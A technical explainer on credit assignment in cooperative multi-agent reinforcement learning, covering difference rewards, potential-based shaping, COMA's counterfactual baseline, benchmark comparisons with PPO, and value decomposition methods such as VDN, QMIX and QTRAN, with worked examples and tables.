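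If neither a formula nor a simulator is available, the designer can train a model to predict $G$ and use its prediction for the missing term. Castellini and colleagues train a network to predict the reward for the current step from the state and everyone's actions. They argue that this is easier than predicting the whole future return, because the reward for a given state and set of actions doesn't change as the agents learn. But the model still has to predict rewards for actions that the agents rarely take, for which it has little data.

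Removing an agent can also put the rest of the team in an unfamiliar situation. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points to this problem in a team of language models, where the difference reward partly reflects how well the remaining model handles a missing input.

### Rovers that see only part of the world

An approximate difference reward can work better than the exact one. In their 2008 study of reward visualisation, Agogino and Tumer also trained teams on the rewards they compared. Thirty simulated rovers moved around a plane in 15-step episodes to observe points of interest. When several rovers observed the same point, the team reward counted only the closest observation. One version of the world stayed the same from episode to episode, and the other changed.

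Agogino and Tumer compared four rewards: the team reward, a purely local reward for a rover's own observations, the exact difference reward, and a difference reward calculated only from what the rover could observe. In the changing world, rovers trained on the purely local reward did worse as training went on because they learned behavior that hurt the team.

The map of reward quality helps explain this. The local reward's factoredness varied across the plane, and the rovers spent most of their time where it was lowest. Averaging factoredness over the whole plane would therefore overstate the reward's quality, as it did for the two search agents.

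In the static world, the partly observed difference reward beat the exact one, although each rover saw less than 3% of the area. A rover that can't see a distant teammate may take credit for a point that the teammate already covers, so its reward is no longer fully factored. But the reward also leaves out the noise from that teammate's movements, which probably helped the rovers more than the occasional misplaced credit hurt them.

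Wolpert and Lawson found the same trade-off between factoredness and noise in teams of 50 agents that could observe only 25% or 75% of the final state. They compared two rewards. The factored reward kept the true team reward and limited only the subtracted term to what the agent could observe. The other limited both terms, which lowered the degree of factoredness to about 90% but removed much of the noise. With linear dynamics, the less factored reward consistently did better at both levels of observation. Even the factored reward with 25% observation beat the ordinary team reward with full observation.

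This advantage was less reliable in a harder task, where most changes lowered the team's score. Three of the four rewards based on partial observation led to worse results as training continued, and one of the less factored rewards finished below even the team reward. So a designer can give up some factoredness for a clearer signal, but it is hard to predict how much.

Purely local rewards also sometimes outperform the difference reward. Devlin and colleagues placed four agents near the centre of a grid, with a point of interest near each corner. Again, only the best observation of each point counted. On a 10-by-10 grid, the local reward did as well as the difference reward. On a 100-by-100 grid, where 5% of moves failed, it did significantly better. They suggest that agents on the smaller grid rarely got in each other's way, so the local reward conflicted little with the team's goal and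 gave a very clear signal. The difference reward gives an agent nothing for approaching a point that a teammate observes better, which could leave the agent with little guidance on a large map.

### When an action has later consequences

The proof at the start of this section assumes that removing agent $i$ removes all effects of its actions. In a task with many steps, designers often calculate a separate difference at each step, removing the agent only from that step. The agent's earlier actions may already have changed the state, and the subtracted term still includes those effects.

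Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert illustrate the problem with a small example. Two agents have two moves each to collect two tokens, worth 10 and 5 points. Agent 1 will reach the 10-point token on its second move. Agent 2 can take that token on its first move, or go the other way and reach the 5-point token on its second.

| Agent 2's plan | Team reward | Agent 2's total if removed one step at a time | Agent 2's total if removed from the whole episode |
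|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 10-point token | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Take the 5-point token | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose agent 2 takes the 10-point token. Its difference reward at the first step is 10, because the team would have collected nothing without it. At the second step, agent 1 arrives at an empty square. If the calculation removes agent 2 only from the second step, the square is still empty and the difference is 0. If it removes agent 2 from the whole episode, the token is still there for agent 1, and the difference is 0 − 10 = −10. The total over both steps is then 0, which is right because agent 2 only took what agent 1 was about to collect. Step-by-step removal rewards agent 2 more for the plan that gives the team less, so it isn't factored.

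Tumer and colleagues tested whole-episode removal in larger versions of the game. With ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid, agents using the Wonderful Life utility came close to the best possible result. Agents rewarded for their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all went for the most valuable ones. The exact Aristocrat utility was impractical to compute, since even ten steps with four possible moves each allow about a million sequences. Tumer and colleagues instead used a version that averaged over only the latest move, but it did no better than the simpler Wonderful Life utility.

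In many tasks, teammates also respond to what the agent does. Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by clamping the agent's effect set, which contains all later states, of any agent, that its current choice could affect. The subtracted term then doesn't depend on that choice, so the reward is factored however the system behaves over time. But the designer has to know what belongs in the set, and *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* notes that designers will often be able to estimate only its most prominent part.

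Rerunning the team from the agent's action to the end of the episode measures the action's later consequences directly, including the teammates' responses. But chance events add more noise over a longer run. Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire. For one trained team, even 256 replays of each action left too much noise to rank the actions.

Researchers disagree about how much step-by-step differences distort learning. Castellini and colleagues subtract an average over the agent's own actions at every step, add up the results, and prove that a policy-gradient method using this total converges to a local optimum. They argue that subtracting something the agent can't influence reduces the variance without changing the gradient on average. Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, reply that this fails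 when the subtraction includes later steps. Li and colleagues appear to be right, because Castellini and colleagues treat the later subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action, but those terms depend on later states, which the current action can change. In the token game, for example, agent 2's first move determines whether a token is left to count at the second step.

Li and colleagues build their alternative on potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for giving a learner extra guidance without changing its goal. Extra rewards can easily backfire. In one experiment that Devlin and colleagues describe, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a destination got a bonus for staying balanced, and it learned to ride in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids this by assigning each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adding

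$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over an episode, the potential of each intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and these cancel. If the final state has potential zero, all that remains is minus the potential of the starting state, which no action can change.

Devlin and colleagues combine this with difference rewards in two ways. In the first, Counterfactual as Potential, the agent gets the team reward, and the potential is the team's score without the agent, $\Phi(s)=G(s_{-i})$. This keeps the Nash equilibria of the original task, the joint policies from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Ordinary difference rewards don't guarantee this in every multi-step task, because they leave the agent's earlier influence in the subtracted term. Counterfactual as Potential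 did significantly better than the team reward alone in the beach and grid tasks, and it needs no expert knowledge of the task.

The other combination, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping, keeps the difference reward and adds a potential that a person designs. On the beach, it learned 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone, but the potential there specified which section each agent should visit, which is nearly the solution. The large grid is a fairer test because its potential only encouraged agents to move away from the centre. The team's result on the grid was 196% better than with the difference reward alone, and also better than with the local reward plus the same potential. A potential that sent agents to slightly overcrowded sections of the beach made the final result worse, so the human advice has to be reasonably good.

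Li and colleagues use the expected reward over the agent's own actions as the potential. Write $r_t$ for the team reward at step $t$ and $\bar r_{i,t}$ for its average over agent $i$'s possible actions at that step. The new reward is

$$r_t+\gamma\,\bar r_{i,t+1}-\bar r_{i,t}.$$

When the learner sums these rewards from step $t$ onward, the only subtracted term left is $\bar r_{i,t}$. The agent's current action can't affect this term, so the gradient is correct on average. But the subtraction makes the agent's credit clearer only for the current step and doesn't remove the noise from later steps.

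To adjust this trade-off, they introduce a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and use the return

$$\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l\left(r_{t+l}-\beta^{\,l+1}\,\bar r_{i,t+l}\right).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary team return, and with $\beta=1$ it is the full sum of step-by-step differences. In a 16-step game, higher values of $\beta$ gave better results. That game favours them because each step's payoff depends only on one agent's current action, so the step-by-step differences miss no influence from earlier actions. In more complicated tasks, they found that subtracting too far into the future can significantly hurt performance.

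The wildfire experiment also calculated the difference reward separately at each step. A crew that clears a firebreak gets credit for the burning it prevents in that step, but none for the spread that the break blocks later. In the one fire Moghaddasi describes in detail, ground crews trained this way preferred to spray water directly on the flames, which is rewarded immediately. Still, the difference reward outperformed the team reward in every paired run, so the clearer signal mattered more in that task than the missing credit for later effects.

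## How does COMA credit a single action?

A difference reward requires the team's score in a situation that never occurred, and a designer without a formula or simulator for that score has to predict it. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent), which trains a network to predict the team's future return and uses the predictions to compare each agent's action with the alternatives. They tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, where a program can't restore an earlier moment and replay it with a different action.

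### Policy gradients and baselines

COMA is a policy-gradient method. Write $\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)$ for the probability that an agent with history $\tau$ takes action $u$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in its policy. If $R$ is the return that follows, the simplest policy-gradient method changes $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)\right].$$

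The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make action $u$ more likely. After each action, the learner takes a step in this direction, with a size proportional to the return. If all returns are positive, every step makes the action just taken more likely, and the policy comes to favor better actions only because their steps are larger.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the return reduces this noise. Actions that do better than the baseline then become more likely, and actions that do worse become less likely. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the action taken. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

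$$\sum_u \pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)\,b = b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_u\pi_\theta(u\mid\tau)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A common baseline is $V$, the expected return from the current situation. If $Q$ is the expected return after a particular action, then $Q-V$ is that action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's average action in that situation. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, as the policy and another, the critic, to estimate $V$ or $Q$.

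In a team with a shared reward, subtracting $V$ still leaves the noise from teammates, because every agent gets the same credit for a run.

### The counterfactual baseline

COMA uses a single central critic to estimate the team's return $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$ from the state $s$ and the agents' joint action $\mathbf{u}$. It uses the critic only during training. After that, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history $\tau_i$.

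Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s action and $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{u})=Q(s,\mathbf{u})-\sum_{u'_i}\pi_i(u'_i\mid\tau_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},u'_i)\big).$$

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. To compute it, the learner keeps the teammates' actions fixed, gets the critic's estimate for every action agent $i$ could have taken, and averages these estimates, weighted by the agent's current action probabilities. It then updates agent $i$'s policy with $A_i$ in place of the return.

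$Q$ counts rewards up to the end of the episode, so it includes the action's later effects and the teammates' responses to them. COMA subtracts a single baseline for the step being evaluated, and the agent's action can't affect that baseline. This avoids the problem with summing step-by-step differences, where the action can change the terms subtracted later.

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent $i$'s own actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, it needs only ten outputs, while a critic with one output per joint action would need ten billion. A single pass through the network gives the value of the action taken and of every alternative. All the agents share this network, and the learner can process them together in one batch.

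### What the baseline changes

Suppose the two search agents each read source A or source B with equal probability, and the critic is exact. Agent 1's baseline is 13, the average of 10 and 16, if agent 2 reads A, and 11 if agent 2 reads B. The advantages match the Aristocrat utility's rewards because COMA's advantage has the same form, with the predicted return in place of $G$.

Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of agent 1 reading A. When agent 1 is equally likely to read A or B, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is ½ for reading A and −½ for reading B. The update is this gradient multiplied by the reward or the advantage, and a positive update makes reading A more likely.

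| Agent 2 reads | Agent 1 reads | Team reward | Advantage | Update from team reward | Update from advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | −3 | 5 | −1.5 |
| A | B | 16 | +3 | −8 | −1.5 |
| B | A | 16 | +5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| B | B | 6 | −5 | −3 | 2.5 |

Both columns of updates average 0.5, so the baseline doesn't change what agent 1 learns on average. But the updates have a variance of 40.25 with the team reward and only 4 with the advantage. With the advantage, agent 1's update depends only on agent 2's choice, whichever source agent 1 tries.

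But most of this improvement doesn't require a counterfactual. Subtracting the average team reward, 12, already reduces the variance to 4.25. The counterfactual baseline matters more in a larger team. If 98 other agents each find one fact or none elsewhere, the variances are as follows.

| Subtracted from the team reward | Variance with 2 agents | Variance with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.25 | 940.6 |
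| Average team reward | 4.25 | 10.4 |
| COMA's baseline | 4 | 4 |

In COMA, as with the Aristocrat utility, the credit for an action changes as the agent's policy changes. Suppose agent 2 reads A and agent 1 has learned to read B 90% of the time. The baseline is now 15.4, so reading B earns only +0.6 instead of +3, even though it is worth just as much to the team. A value-based learner that stored the earlier figure would now have an outdated estimate. Foerster and colleagues say that COMA avoids this self-consistency problem because the baseline's average contribution to the policy gradient is zero, whatever the current policy is.

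### Why an unbiased gradient is different from a factored reward

With an exact critic, COMA's advantage is factored with respect to the team's expected return, for the same reason that a difference reward is factored. But a learner can have this property without having the right gradient on average, and vice versa.

Suppose agent 1's critic takes only agent 1's action as input. If agent 2 chooses at random, reading A gives an average team reward of 13 and reading B gives 11, so agent 1's advantages are +1 and −1 whichever source agent 2 reads. This credit isn't factored, because it favors A even when agent 2 also reads A. Yet every update is exactly 0.5, which is the correct average, so the updates have no variance. Agent 1 can't see agent 2's choice, so it can only learn which source is better on average.

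The odd scheme from the first section has the opposite defect. It is factored, but it multiplies the team reward by five when agent 2 reads B and only adds 100 when agent 2 reads A. If agent 2 reads A three times out of four, agent 1 gets the team 2 more facts on average by reading B. But under the odd scheme, agent 1's own reward is 8 higher on average when it reads A, so it learns to read A. Subtracting a baseline cannot cause this, because it shifts the rewards for all of the agent's actions by the same amount.

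In practice, a critic that uses only the agent's own action is hard to train because it has to learn its averages from the noisy team reward, and those averages change as the teammates learn. If it does learn them, its estimates average out the teammates' choices, while a central critic's estimates still vary with those choices at each update. Amato notes that central critics often produce noisier policy updates for this reason, and that under mild assumptions the two kinds of critic have the same gradient in theory.

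Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, measured how much extra variance a central critic causes, assuming that both kinds of critic are exact. Without a baseline, the extra variance can grow linearly with the number of agents. With COMA's baseline, it is at most

$$\frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the size of the largest advantage agent $i$ can have, $B_i$ is the largest size of $\nabla\log\pi_i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The number of agents no longer appears. For the search agents, who make only one choice, $\gamma$ is zero and the limit is $(5\times\tfrac12)^2=6.25$, compared with an actual extra variance of 4.

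The remaining noise can still be large, for example when one agent can undo all its teammates' mistakes with a single action. Kuba and colleagues derive a baseline that minimises this noise. In their example, an agent takes one action 80% of the time and two others 10% of the time each, and the three actions are worth 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7. Policy gradients react more strongly to rare actions, so the best baseline gives those actions more weight and comes to about 43.7, which reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673. On three easy StarCraft maps, COMA also trained more steadily and earned higher rewards with this baseline.

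### When the critic is wrong

An error in the baseline only adds noise if it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But COMA also takes the first term, $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$, from the critic, and an error there can reverse the sign of an action's credit. Suppose the critic hasn't learned that duplicate facts count only once and adds up what each agent brings back. When agent 2 reads A, the critic predicts 20 if agent 1 also reads A and 16 if agent 1 reads B. The baseline is then 18, so agent 1 gets +2 for duplicating agent 2's work, when the true credit is −3, and −2 for reading the other source, when the true credit is +3.

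Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal joint policy if the critic has a suitable form and learns sufficiently faster than the policies. In practice, the critic has to estimate the value of alternative actions that the agents have rarely tried, while their policies keep changing.

Amato describes another source of error, which affects critics that use the true state but not the agents' histories. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it before opening one. The state is the tiger's position, which listening doesn't change. A critic that uses only the state therefore gives no credit for listening, even though listening is how the agents find out which door is safe. The COMA paper uses the true state where it is available, which Amato considers incorrect. A critic that uses both the state and the histories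 doesn't have this problem.

Research on language models gives some direct evidence of how inaccurate critics can be. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a two-agent team, a trained critic's ranking of alternative messages had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with a reference ranking from actual continuations. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats a critic's estimate as a proxy until somebody has calibrated it against suitable evidence, such as real continuations.

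### COMA's StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues had teams of three to five units fight equal teams controlled by the game's built-in AI. A separate agent controlled each unit and could see only as far as the unit could shoot. All the agents received the same reward at each step, which was the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took. They also earned 10 points for each kill, and 200 points plus the team's remaining health for a win.

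The experiments compared COMA with simpler actor-critic methods that shared its training scheme. In the two independent versions, each critic used only what its own agent could see, and estimated either $V$ or $Q$. Central-V used a central critic that estimated the value of the state. Central-QV had a central critic for $Q$, as COMA does, but subtracted $V$ instead of the counterfactual baseline. Each method had 35 training runs per map. The table gives the average percentage of battles won at the end of training, and the result for a simple hand-written rule under which the units advanced and attacked one enemy at a time.

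| Team | Better independent version | Central-V | Central-QV | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average of the learned methods on every map. The comparison with central-QV is the best test of the counterfactual baseline, because the two methods differ only in what they subtract. COMA led central-QV by between 4 and 10 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on three of the four maps. On three maps, switching from independent critics to central-QV made a bigger difference than adding the counterfactual baseline. With the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, COMA scored 16 points below the hand-written rule.

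### Simpler methods on a shared reward

Methods with no counterfactual did better in later experiments. Many of them use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one, and typically gives the learner no further benefit once the change exceeds about 20% of the old value. For example, if a successful action had a probability of 50%, the learner gains nothing in that update from raising it above 60%.

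In independent PPO, each agent learns from the team reward and has a critic that uses only that agent's observations. Multi-agent PPO gives the critic information about the whole team. Both critics estimate $V$ rather than $Q$, so neither provides values for comparing alternative actions.

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues tested independent PPO on a standard set of StarCraft battles. On three hard maps it won 80%, 60% and 90% of battles, while the published figures for multi-agent PPO were 0%, 9% and 80%. Without its limit on policy changes, independent PPO did poorly on all six maps studied, and lowering the learning rate didn't fix this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that, on four cooperative benchmarks, PPO with little tuning was also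 competitive with methods that reuse old data.

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) compared nine methods, including COMA, on 25 tasks with shared rewards. COMA was among the worst on most of them. The researchers tuned each method on one task from each of four environments, and the table shows the returns on those four tasks (higher is better). Multi-agent A2C is an actor-critic method with a central critic for $V$ and without PPO's limit on policy updates.

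| Task used for tuning | COMA | Multi-agent A2C | Independent PPO | Multi-agent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent guides another to a landmark | −30.4 | −10.7 | −13.1 | −10.7 |
| StarCraft, mixed team of eight | 18.9 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| Three agents collect food on a grid | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Four robots deliver warehouse shelves | 1.2 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 |

COMA was competitive only in the StarCraft battle. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain its weaker results on the other tasks, because Papoudakis and colleagues chose its settings on these tasks. PPO's limit on updates doesn't explain them either, because multi-agent A2C has no such limit and still beat COMA on all four tasks. Multi-agent A2C is essentially the same method as central-V, which COMA beat in the 2017 experiments.

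The most likely cause is COMA's critic. Papoudakis and colleagues found very high variance in its advantage estimates, although in theory the counterfactual baseline should reduce variance. The theory assumes an exact critic, but COMA has to learn the value of every joint action, whereas A2C and PPO learn only the value of the situation. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that such large critics need more frequent rewards to learn. In the warehouse, the robots get no reward until they complete a delivery.

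A newer comparison, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 methods on harder tasks and again found COMA among the worst overall. In a small simulated kitchen where two cooks prepare soup, multi-agent PPO scored 280, multi-agent A2C 287 and COMA 0.2. COMA did better when five agents had to spread out over five landmarks, scoring −2,003 compared with −1,910 for multi-agent PPO and −2,313 for multi-agent A2C. This time COMA, A2C and PPO all ran with default settings, so the results are weaker evidence of what a well-tuned COMA could do. In the September 2026 edition of his introduction, Amato calls COMA very influential but says that it isn't widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

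### Do these benchmarks require much credit assignment?

One reply is that the benchmarks are a poor test of credit assignment. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft battles may let agents coordinate in a series of easy steps rather than all at once, which would suit independent learners. Papoudakis and colleagues found that in the smaller battles and most food-collecting tasks, an agent can do fairly well with little coordination, using only its own observations. If so, good results for PPO in these tasks don't show that a shared reward would be enough in a team whose members depend heavily on one another.

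This could explain why the simpler methods do well, but not why COMA does so badly. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose tasks that need close coordination, such as collecting an item that several agents must pick up at the same time, and COMA still failed at most of them. However, these tasks are also hard to explore, and agents that almost never succeed have little reward to learn from, however well a method divides the credit. Foerster and colleagues had already found that exploration, rather than the central critic, was the main obstacle to using COMA in larger teams.

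The teams are also small. Papoudakis and colleagues used two to ten agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report results for teams of up to about ten. In the search example, with two agents, the counterfactual baseline barely improved on the ordinary one, but with a hundred it reduced the variance by more than half. So in these benchmarks COMA has little teammate noise to remove, while its critic is still harder to learn.

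The results are therefore stronger evidence against COMA's learned critic than against counterfactual credit in general. In the wildfire experiment, difference rewards from a simulator did beat the team reward.

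## When can a team's value be split into per-agent values, as QMIX does?

COMA trains a critic to value joint actions and separate policies to choose them. Value decomposition methods do both with a set of values for each agent, one for each of its own actions. The learner combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's return and trains everything together on the team reward. After training, each agent independently picks the action it values most. The designer doesn't write local rewards, because the per-agent values are learned from the team reward.

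These methods extend Q-learning, in which a learner estimates the return $Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)$ that follows the joint action $\mathbf u$ when the agents have the histories $\boldsymbol\tau$. After a step that earns the reward $r$ and leads to the histories $\boldsymbol\tau'$, the learner moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf u'}Q(\boldsymbol\tau',\mathbf u').$$

Searching every joint action for the highest team value is impractical in a large team. If combining each agent's highest-valued action always gives the best joint action, the learner only has to compare each agent's values separately, 100 in all for ten agents with ten actions each.

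### The Individual-Global-Max condition

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition Individual-Global-Max, or IGM. Per-agent values $Q_i$ satisfy it if the best joint actions are exactly those in which every agent takes one of its own highest-valued actions:

$$\mathbf u\in\arg\max Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\cdot)\iff u_i\in\arg\max Q_i(\tau_i,\cdot)\ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

IGM concerns only the best joint action and allows any values for the rest. In a single decision with one best joint action, a split can always satisfy IGM by giving each agent a value of 1 for its part of that joint action and 0 for its other actions. IGM can be impossible to satisfy when the agents see different things, for example if agent 1's best action depends on something that only agent 2 has observed. When a suitable split exists, the hard part is finding it, since the learner doesn't know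 the best joint action in advance.

The two search agents have two equally good joint choices, because it doesn't matter which agent reads source A and which reads source B. No split can make exactly these two choices the best, because each agent would have to value both sources equally, and then all four pairs would tie. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require only that the agents' highest-valued actions together form one of the best joint actions. A split that sends agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B meets this requirement.

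### Adding and mixing the values

The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the per-agent values:

$$Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)\approx\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,u_i).$$

A sum is highest when each term is highest, so IGM holds for the sum. But the individual terms don't estimate any agent's return, because adding 100 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 100 from all of agent 2's leaves every sum and every choice the same.

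Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a more flexible combination, $Q_{tot}$, that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is monotonic mixing, in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team value. QMIX combines the agents' values with a small neural network whose non-negative weights guarantee this condition. Other networks, called hypernetworks, take the full state of the environment as input and produce the mixing weights, using absolute values to keep them non-negative. The state therefore determines how much each agent's value counts at that moment. If the state were an input to the mixing network instead, the non-negative weights would also restrict its effect on the team value. After training, the agents need neither the state nor the mixing network.

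Rashid and colleagues illustrate the gain with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the team will play. The first gives the team a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, both agents choose between A and B, and the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The second game's reward can't be written as a sum of per-agent values, because agent 1's switch from A to B adds 1 if agent 2 chooses A and 7 if agent 2 chooses B. VDN estimated the second game's best outcome at 6.51, so its agents chose the first game and got 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8, so its agents chose the second game and got 8.

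### How the conditions compare with factoredness

The conditions differ in what they require when one agent switches from one action to another.

| Condition | What it requires of the joint value |
|---|---|
| Additivity (VDN) | A switch by one agent changes the value by the same amount whatever the others do |
| Monotonic mixing (QMIX) | A switch that raises the value in one context never lowers it in another |
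| IGM | The agents' own favourite actions together form a best joint action |

Additivity implies monotonic mixing, which implies IGM. Neither implication runs the other way.

A per-agent value depends only on the agent's own history and action, so it resembles a purely local reward. As shown earlier, such a reward can be factored if and only if the team reward ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agents do. Monotonic mixing requires almost the same of the joint value, but it allows ties, so switching actions may help in one context and make no difference in another.

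IGM is much weaker than factoredness. For example, the split that sends agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B satisfies IGM but isn't factored. If agent 2 reads A by mistake, agent 1's value is still higher for A than for B, although the team would gain six facts if agent 1 moved to B. The difference reward is factored, but which source has the higher reward depends on what the other agent does, so an agent that must choose alone can't use it to decide which source to read.

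In QMIX, an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what its teammates do at the same moment, but it can depend on their earlier actions if the agent has seen them. If agent 2 learned which source agent 1 had picked before making its own choice, it could rank B higher after one history and A higher after another. But an agent that can't observe what it needs to may rank its actions wrongly, and Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX then can't represent the true value either.

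VDN and QMIX always satisfy IGM with respect to the value they have learned. When the true value doesn't have the required form, the learned value can be a poor estimate of it, and the agents' individually greedy actions will still jointly maximize that estimate.

### Splitting the value for the two search agents

The search example violates both the additive and monotonic conditions, because each agent's better source depends on the other agent's choice. The table shows the fits to the team reward with the lowest squared error, weighting all four pairs equally.

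| Agent 1 reads | Agent 2 reads | Team reward | Best additive fit | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| A | B | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| B | A | 16 | 12 | 14 |
| B | B | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Averaged over the other agent's choices, reading A gives the team two more facts than reading B, so the additive fit assigns A a value two higher than B for each agent. Both agents therefore read A, and the team gets 10 facts instead of the 16 it would get if one of them read B.

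The monotonic fit ranks A above B for both agents, so it can't value a mixed pair above the pair where both read A. The closest it can get is giving all three pairs their average, 14, which means it can't distinguish the worst of the three from the other two. The agents still don't choose among the three at random. The fit gives 14 when agent 1 reads A and agent 2 reads B, but 6 when both read B, so agent 1's own value for A must be strictly higher than its value for B. The same is true of agent 2, so both read A again.

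A monotonic fit could rank the sources differently for the two agents and give the correct 16 when agent 1 reads A and agent 2 reads B. But then its value for the reverse arrangement could be no higher than its value for either duplicate pair, and all three would be about 10.7. This fit would lead to the right choice, but its total squared error would be 50.7, compared with 24 for the fit in the table.

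Equal weighting describes agents that explore at random. Later in training, agents mostly take their current favourite actions, so those dominate the data. Suppose agent 1 favours A, agent 2 favours B, and each takes its other source 5% of the time. The reverse arrangement hardly ever occurs, so undervaluing it adds little to the fitting error, and the best monotonic fit keeps the agents apart. If both favour A instead, the best fit to the new data makes both favour B, because either agent improves the result by switching alone. The next fit makes both favour A again. A real network changes gradually, so one agent may well switch first and end the cycle.

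*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a related finding from the work on MAVEN, an extension of QMIX. QMIX's restriction can stop it from learning the best policy, and more random exploration makes the problem worse.

### QTRAN and a game with a penalty for miscoordination

QTRAN doesn't need the per-agent values to reproduce the joint value everywhere. It learns the joint value $Q$ with an unrestricted network and also learns per-agent values, whose sum has to match $Q$ only at the agents' own choice. Write $\bar{\mathbf u}$ for the joint action made up of each agent's favourite. Son and colleagues require

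$$\sum_i Q_i(\tau_i,u_i)+V(\boldsymbol\tau)-Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf u)\ \begin{cases}=0 & \text{if }\mathbf u=\bar{\mathbf u},\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V$ is a correction that doesn't depend on the actions. The sum is highest at $\bar{\mathbf u}$, because that is where each of its terms is highest. The joint value never exceeds the sum plus $V$, and equals it at $\bar{\mathbf u}$. So no joint action can be better than $\bar{\mathbf u}$, and IGM holds.

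Son and colleagues also argue that any per-agent values that satisfy IGM meet this condition after suitable rescaling. For a single decision with one best joint action, shrinking the gaps between each agent's values far enough keeps the sum above the joint value for every other joint action. Amato cautions that the published proofs don't show that QTRAN can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM.

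Ties are a problem here too. For the search agents, the corrected sum would have to equal 16 at both mixed pairs. This is possible only if each agent values both sources equally, so the values don't help the agents choose between them. If one arrangement were worth even slightly more, QTRAN's condition would allow a split that selects it.

Son and colleagues tested the methods on a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 8 if both choose A, loses 12 if only one does, and gets 0 otherwise. All methods trained for 20,000 steps on randomly chosen actions, so the training data included every outcome many times. The table lists agent 1's action first.

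| Joint action | True payoff | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN (sum of per-agent values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| A, B | −12 | −4.57 | −8.08 | 6.13 |
| B, A | −12 | −4.35 | −8.08 | 2.10 |
| B, B | 0 | −3.51 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| The agents' choice | | C, B | B, C | A, A |
| Payoff of that choice | | 0 | 0 | 8 |

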